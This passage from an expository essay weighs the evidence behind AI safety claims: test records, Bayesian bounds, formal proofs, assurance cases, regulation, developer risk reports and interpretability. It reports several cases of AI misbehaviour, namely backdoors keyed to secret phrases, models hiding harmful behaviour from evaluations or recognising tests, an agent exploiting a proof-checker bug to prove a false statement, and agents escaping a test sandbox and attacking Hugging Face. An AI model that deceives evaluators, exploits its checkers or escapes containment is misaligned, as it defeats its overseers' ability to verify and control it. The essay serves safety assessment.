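The limits on rare failures assume that the assessor knows nothing beyond the test results. Bayesian methods combine the results with earlier evidence, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2011, requires the assessor to specify only part of this prior belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

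Suppose an assessor wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Before testing, good evidence about its design makes the assessor 90% sure that it fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 90%, and otherwise just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean tests, the odds that the system meets the target are

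9 · e^(−n/100,000) / e^(−n/10,000) = 9 · e^(0.00009n).

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 8,300 tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who is only 50% sure beforehand would need about 32,700 tests, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the number required.

The same calculation applies to driverless cars. If an assessor were 90% sure before testing that the cars' death rate was at most a tenth of that of human drivers, 76 million miles without a death would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Even with such prior confidence, a target of one failure in a billion hours would still require about 95,000 years of testing.

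A belief that the program has no faults helps much more. If the assessor is 90% sure of this, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is at least 97%, even under the least favourable assumptions about the remaining 10%, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Testing for t hours can't justify the initial 90% confidence, but a proof that the program meets its specification might.

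Another approach measures how close a model came to failing a test it passed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can calculate how likely a harmful answer was even if the model didn't produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates this probability for a moderate number of questions and examines how the highest value grows as the sample gets larger.

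For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Increasing the number of questions tenfold has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The 1,000 tests would probably have produced no harmful answers, but the trend in their risks would still be clear evidence of danger in wider use.

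Jones and colleagues found that such trends could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour across up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had sampled. The method improves on counting failures, but it relies on the trend continuing and on users asking questions like those in the sample. A backdoor that responds only to one secret phrase wouldn't produce a trend, because questions without the phrase might have almost no chance of triggering it.

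Knowledge of a system's structure can cover cases that nobody has tested. Shen accepts that it is especially useful for finding failures, and gives the example of an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who knows this can predict, without testing it, that the classifier will miss sauce when there is no spoon. Some structural facts also support positive claims. For instance, if a network's structure makes it ignore the order of its inputs, reordering them will never change the output. Shen counts such proofs as evidence about behaviour, so even Shen, who argues against the need for interpretability, doesn't rely on test results alone.

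### When a record is enough

Relying on a record of tests is sound if failures show up quickly, each one does limited harm, and the conditions of use stay close to those of the tests. If people can tolerate a failure rate of r, they need about 3/r uses without a failure under those conditions. For example, if they accept one bad film recommendation in ten, 30 good ones in a row are enough. Everyday weather forecasts also meet the three requirements, whether or not anyone understands the neural network that made them.

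Human supervision can make a moderate test record acceptable by limiting the harm from failures. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments in medicine and finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. If a doctor checks an opaque program's reading of a scan against other evidence, some of its mistakes will do no harm. This works only if the doctor can detect the mistakes and keeps looking for them after a long run of correct readings.

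Waymo's record is a good reason to expect fewer injuries on the kinds of streets where its cars have driven most, as long as software updates don't make the cars less safe. It is weak evidence that they will behave safely at a freeway closure.

The hardest cases are systems in which one failure could kill many people. The tolerable failure rate is so low that testers could show the system meets it only by using the system on a huge scale before they knew it was safe. If the system had a dangerous flaw, the first clear evidence in the record might be a disaster.

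## What a safety claim can assert, and on what conditions

An exact safety claim has four parts: the system, its use, the specification it satisfies and the assumptions under which it does so. Without them, the word "safe" gives people little to check. For the braking car, the claim might be that a certain model, braking from at most 30 m/s on public roads, stops within 155 m if the brakes work, the road is level and the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.3. The earlier proof covers every case in which those assumptions hold, but it can't show how often they do.

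### When the assumptions fail

Let F mean that the system fails and A that all the assumptions hold. Either they hold or they don't, so

P(F) = P(F | A) · P(A) + P(F | not A) · P(not A).

P(A) and P(F | not A) are both at most 1. Replacing them with 1 can only make the right side larger, which gives

P(F) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A).

A flawless proof makes the first term zero. But if the proof rests on a world model, a description of the system's environment, that has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, the limit is still 1%. The proof alone can't support a claim that failure is less likely than that.

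The true risk may be smaller, because a system can work even when an assumption fails. Suppose 1% of stops are on ice, with μ at 0.1. On ice, the car needs more than 155 m to stop only if it is going faster than about 17 m/s when it starts braking. If that happens in a fifth of the icy stops, the car fails in 0.2% of all stops. But claiming 0.2% instead of 1% requires evidence about how fast people drive on ice.

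The inequality also applies to tests. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but only if the tests resemble actual use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, another million tests of the same kind won't reduce that chance.

### Arguments that may be flawed

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied this reasoning to disasters that are very unlikely but could kill billions of people. Here A means that the argument for safety is sound. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the total chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure,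 and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption, because Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model can be incomplete, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7. The calculation can contain a mistake, such as the mix of imperial and metric units that made NASA lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. If the chances of these flaws are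 0.1%, 1% and 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 1.2%. A perfectly checked proof removes only the calculation errors, which leaves about 1.1%.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubts about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that nothing could ever reassure us, because every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed in only one case in 10,000. Independence matters because if there is a 0.5% chance that both arguments rely on the same false measurement, the chance that both are flawed is at least 0.5%.

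The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An analysis for the RHIC collider in New York used about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The flaw was treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. The researchers' corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw only sets an upper limit on the extra risk.

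The difficulty remained for the larger collider at CERN in Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster there, although one had mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. The collider has run for years without a disaster, but it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

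### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for proving that AI systems are safe makes the assumptions part of the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
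- The **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A verifier that examines a network alone can only relate the network's inputs to its outputs. A world model lets people specify outcomes, such as "no pedestrian is hit".

The case for this approach begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They expect advanced AI to need similar support from theory, partly because its use will create situations that no test has covered.

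If the verifier and world model establish that an output is acceptable, nobody needs to know how the network produced it, so the AI system can stay opaque. But people have to be able to trust the world model, which describes the system's surroundings, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable if possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can read is near the bottom. Higher up are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The researchers accept that building a model by hand, as engineers have done for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, may be impossible for an AI system that deals with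 the economy or with people in general. A computer would then have to learn the model from data, and learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

A world model can be a conservative over-approximation, which allows a range of events that includes everything likely to occur, rather than an exact prediction. The verifier must then prove that the system is safe throughout that range. For the car, the model could allow any μ down to 0.05 instead of 0.3. Hardly any road is more slippery than that, so the assumption rarely fails. But a car that must always be able to stop within 50 m could then never exceed 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, even on dry roads. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by specifying a set of things a person might do and proving safety for each. Widening this set also makes the claim more secure but the system less useful.

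Monitoring the conditions of a safety claim can reduce the risk that they fail unnoticed. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry name modelling the environment as one of five main challenges, since designers may not know which variables to include. They suggest identifying what the proof must assume about the environment and checking those assumptions while the system runs. For example, a car that detects ice can slow down. If an assumption fails in 1% of cases, a monitor catches 90% of those failures, and the car responds in time, the failure goes unhandled in only 0.1% of cases. This works only for assumptions that the designers have listed.

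Errors in a world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this is 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

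### Proofs and the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that for most serious AI threats nobody can represent the relevant part of the world in symbols accurately enough. As a realistic example of successful verification, Dickson cites the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal faults wouldn't make the software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

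Dickson doubts that better models will close the gap soon. A proof that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The starting data are also missing, and a project at Google took years to map just a millionth of a human brain. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about DNA and estimates that the necessary biology would take a thousand years of progress.

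Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in its proof. Someone would have to inspect the machine's circuits for defects and hidden changes, which a person using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on tests alone. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker because an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give people a model they can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the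 model has to include human behaviour.

The dispute is partly about what "guarantee" means. Dickson mostly attacks the promise of a zero failure rate and would accept formal models for rough estimates. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already counts a limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. Bridges also fit Dickson's description, because engineers used better theory to make them much safer without ever proving that one would stand.

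Restricting the claim to a narrow domain is a more effective reply. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, writes that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Omohundro wants to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that certain attackers can't extract a cryptographic key. Another participant agrees that programmers could prove such things about their own software. But they couldn't prove that their program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database by sending it ordinary requests, because the proof would need to cover every system the program might affect.

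The narrow reply also applies to DNA. Proving that a machine won't make the sequences on a list doesn't require simulating the human body. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine wouldn't block a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. It suggests turning part of what a network has learned into verified code. It compares this to a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket but not for how they recognise their mother.

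Specifications such as "do no harm" remain the hardest part. Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of checking meaning are NP-complete. As with neural networks, NP-completeness doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases.

### What a proof relies on

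*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) divides the assumptions behind any safety proof for a computer system into four. The verifier must be sound, the theory it uses must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical description must match the system in use. If any of these is false, the system may be unsafe despite the proof.

Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the failure. The earlier proof that a chaotic sequence never leaves the range from 0 to 1 had this form.

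Even the first of the four assumptions has failed in practice. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in its proof checker that an OpenAI model had helped find. A later version fixed three more soundness problems, one of which an AI agent had used to construct two proofs of a false statement. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in both.

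A real system failed to match its description in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses to get out through the component that supplied software packages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A barrier of this kind can make it unnecessary to prove anything about the agents themselves, but someone has to show that every way out passes through it.

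Kang and Kim conclude that only a proof can assure safety, and that a system with a perfect test record is at best a "lucky guesser". This follows from their definition, which doesn't allow degrees of assurance. By that standard, ten clean tests and ten million are equally inadequate, although they justify very different upper limits on the failure rate. The distinction between proof and testing is useful if an attacker is searching for the one input that makes the system fail. For a brake on ordinary roads, good evidence of a small failure rate may be enough.

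### Assurance cases

Safety claims about real systems rely on a combination of proofs, tests and judgement. An assurance case sets out how these are supposed to fit together in a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that an automatic brake doesn't add an unacceptable risk on city streets. Narrower claims support it, such as that the camera network detects pedestrians and that the brakes respond in time, and evidence supports each of these.

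*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, 2023) examines where such arguments are weak by looking separately at what they assert about the context, the evidence and the inferences. For the brake, the context includes the kinds of street and weather, the evidence might be a detection rate of 99.9% on test images, and the inference is the step from that rate to the claim that the car will brake for pedestrians. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. The test images may leave out people in wheelchairs, the labels may contain errors, or the missed images may all come from one approach to a crossing, in which case the car would miss the same person in every frame.

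Burton and Herd relate the uncertainty in the argument to two kinds of complexity. A complex task is hard to specify completely, since nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like. A complex model makes it hard to infer how the system will behave on untested inputs. The braking formula is a simple model, but its task is still complex if it has to work safely on any road in any weather. Replacing a network with a formula removes only the second difficulty. A proof about the network would also help with the second difficulty, but not with an incomplete specification.

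They recommend combining numerical evidence with qualitative argument and revising the case after the system goes into use. After an incident, people should check which assertion it contradicts. The runway accident in Warsaw, for example, contradicted the assertion that an aircraft has landed only when both main wheels carry weight.

An assurance case can also look more rigorous than it is, since a neat diagram may contain a weak inference. Its advantage is that outsiders can find and challenge the weak step.

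### What regulators ask for

European rules mostly require this kind of documented argument. Neither aviation guidance nor the EU's AI Act generally requires a mathematical proof or a full explanation of a network.

Traditional certification traces each line of an aircraft's software to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a trained network. In the 2024 edition of its guidance for machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead asks developers to control the whole process that produces the network, an approach it calls "learning assurance". Developers must define the conditions of operation, show that the data are complete and representative of those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and is robust. They must also separately verify the version that runs on the aircraft, because converting a network for other hardware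 can change its outputs. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, not fully autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed rules.

Most of learning assurance is about the P(not A) term in the inequality. It gives reasons to believe that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, but it can't show that a network never fails.

The EU's AI Act applies to many more kinds of product. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of machines, it requires risk management throughout the system's life, suitable data, human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. The system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The remaining risk must be acceptable, which implies it need not be zero. These duties were due to apply from August 2026,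 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require providers to explain how the models work internally.

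### What a frontier developer claims

The developers of the most capable AI models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and behaviour, and risk reports, which present arguments about how dangerous it is. Anthropic's 2026 reports come close to assurance cases. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote that four general claims support the report's conclusion. The first is that models trained with current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. The second is that Anthropic found no evidence of such goals in an assessment that included simulated scenarios, monitoring, outside tests and interpretability.

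The third claim, that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment, supports the second. Anthropic lists interpretability as evidence for this claim too, but calls those investigations "exploratory" and includes them alongside behavioural evidence, such as whether the model recognises tests. The fourth claim, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, is that the model has limited ability to reason opaquely and to act on its own. No claim therefore rests on interpretability alone.

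Such an argument can stop holding when the model changes. METR points out that the February report covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the later Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model treats opaque reasoning and the ability to keep secrets as separate topics. Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at solving problems without written reasoning weakens any argument that relies on models being bad at this.

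The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is cautious in a different way. Its summary of alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions) begins with behavioural tests, in which Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This finding compares how the two models behaved in tests, so it doesn't give a probability of harm.

Outside reviewers can find flaws that a report's writers miss. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that another part of the February report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticises the reasoning as a whole, particularly the use of a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. This is direct evidence that an argument from a leading laboratory can be unsound, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

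In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same report disclosed that an assumption had failed: the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons didn't run for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Even a proof that the classifiers catch every dangerous request would not have covered traffic that never reached them.

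The August report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment by what happens inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report refers to interpretability tools "that may not currently exist" and says that misaligned computation need not be observable. Good behaviour therefore doesn't prove alignment, and nobody can yet check directly whether a model meets the definition.

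### What a clean inspection is worth

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the August report, objects that Anthropic infers low risk from a lack of evidence for hidden misalignment. It adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's July test when it published the report. Finding no misalignment is evidence that there is none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the inspection was to detect misalignment if it existed.

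Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, that an inspection would detect it with probability s, and that the inspection never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance as

0.1(1 − s)/(1 − 0.1s).

With s at 10%, the chance falls only from 10% to 9.1%. With s at 50%, it falls to 5.3%, and with s at 90%, to 1.1%. To lower the chance to 1 in 10,000, the inspection would have to detect about 99.9% of such tendencies. Nobody has measured s for real models, because researchers would need to know which of them have hidden tendencies. They can measure s only on models in which they have planted such a tendency.

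In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that interpretability will raise this detection rate. He compares the goal to a brain scan that would have a high chance of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, and aims to reliably detect most problems by 2027. The check would be partly independent of behaviour, so it could help if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

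Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues the opposite in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda argues that current tools leave errors and unexplained parts, so researchers can't conclude that a model has no deceptive mechanism just because they haven't found one. Behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses, and Nanda supports using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

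The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An inspection that finds most problems would be valuable. At s = 90%, it would reduce a 10% risk about ninefold, but it couldn't support a claim that the risk is one in a million. The papers disagree mainly about how high the detection rate can go, and there is little evidence either way for models that might actively hide their reasoning.

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on more practical problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift.

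*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the University of Oxford, supports a limited role for interpretability. It describes the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer as largely untested. Interpretability has found things that tests missed. When researchers trained models to hide a harmful behaviour from standard evaluations, others could still detect it from the numbers inside the network. But AI agents investigating models did not clearly do better with a current interpretability tool than with behavioural evidence alone.

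The survey warns mainly against false confidence. In a hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. If such a mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would always recognise it when examining it, the detection rate s is 30%. Finding nothing then lowers the 10% risk only to 7.2%. The detection rate may be lower still if the team examines a replacement network, which can lack the mechanism even when the original model has it.

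Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to state which parts of the model the researchers examined and with what tools. Others can check the claim "We found no deception mechanism among the components we ranked highest", whereas "The model has no deception mechanism" goes beyond the evidence. They recommend combining interpretability with tests, attacks and, where possible, formal verification. The inequality implies that this combination works best if the methods fail for different reasons. A model that hides its intentions in both its behaviour and its internal computation could defeat two of the methods at once.

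### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's finding of no evidence for dangerous goals describes what people observed. A statistical limit would require a known detection rate, and a proof would require an exact definition of a dangerous goal. The table shows what each kind of claim needs.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Uncertainty it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The system passed all 10,000 tests | Complete records of the tests, including failures | How it behaves in any other case |
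| Statistically bounded | It fails in at most 3 of 10,000 uses, with 95% confidence | Enough independent tests that resemble the use | Whether the use stays like the tests, and whether someone can trigger rare failures |
| Proved in a model | Every output meets the specification, given the world model | A proof from a sound verifier | Whether the specification and world model are right, and whether the system in use is the one in the proof |
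| True in the world | The system causes no more than the stated harm in the stated use | A proof or statistical limit, validation of every assumption, and monitoring during use | Influences that nobody has listed, and changes since the last check |
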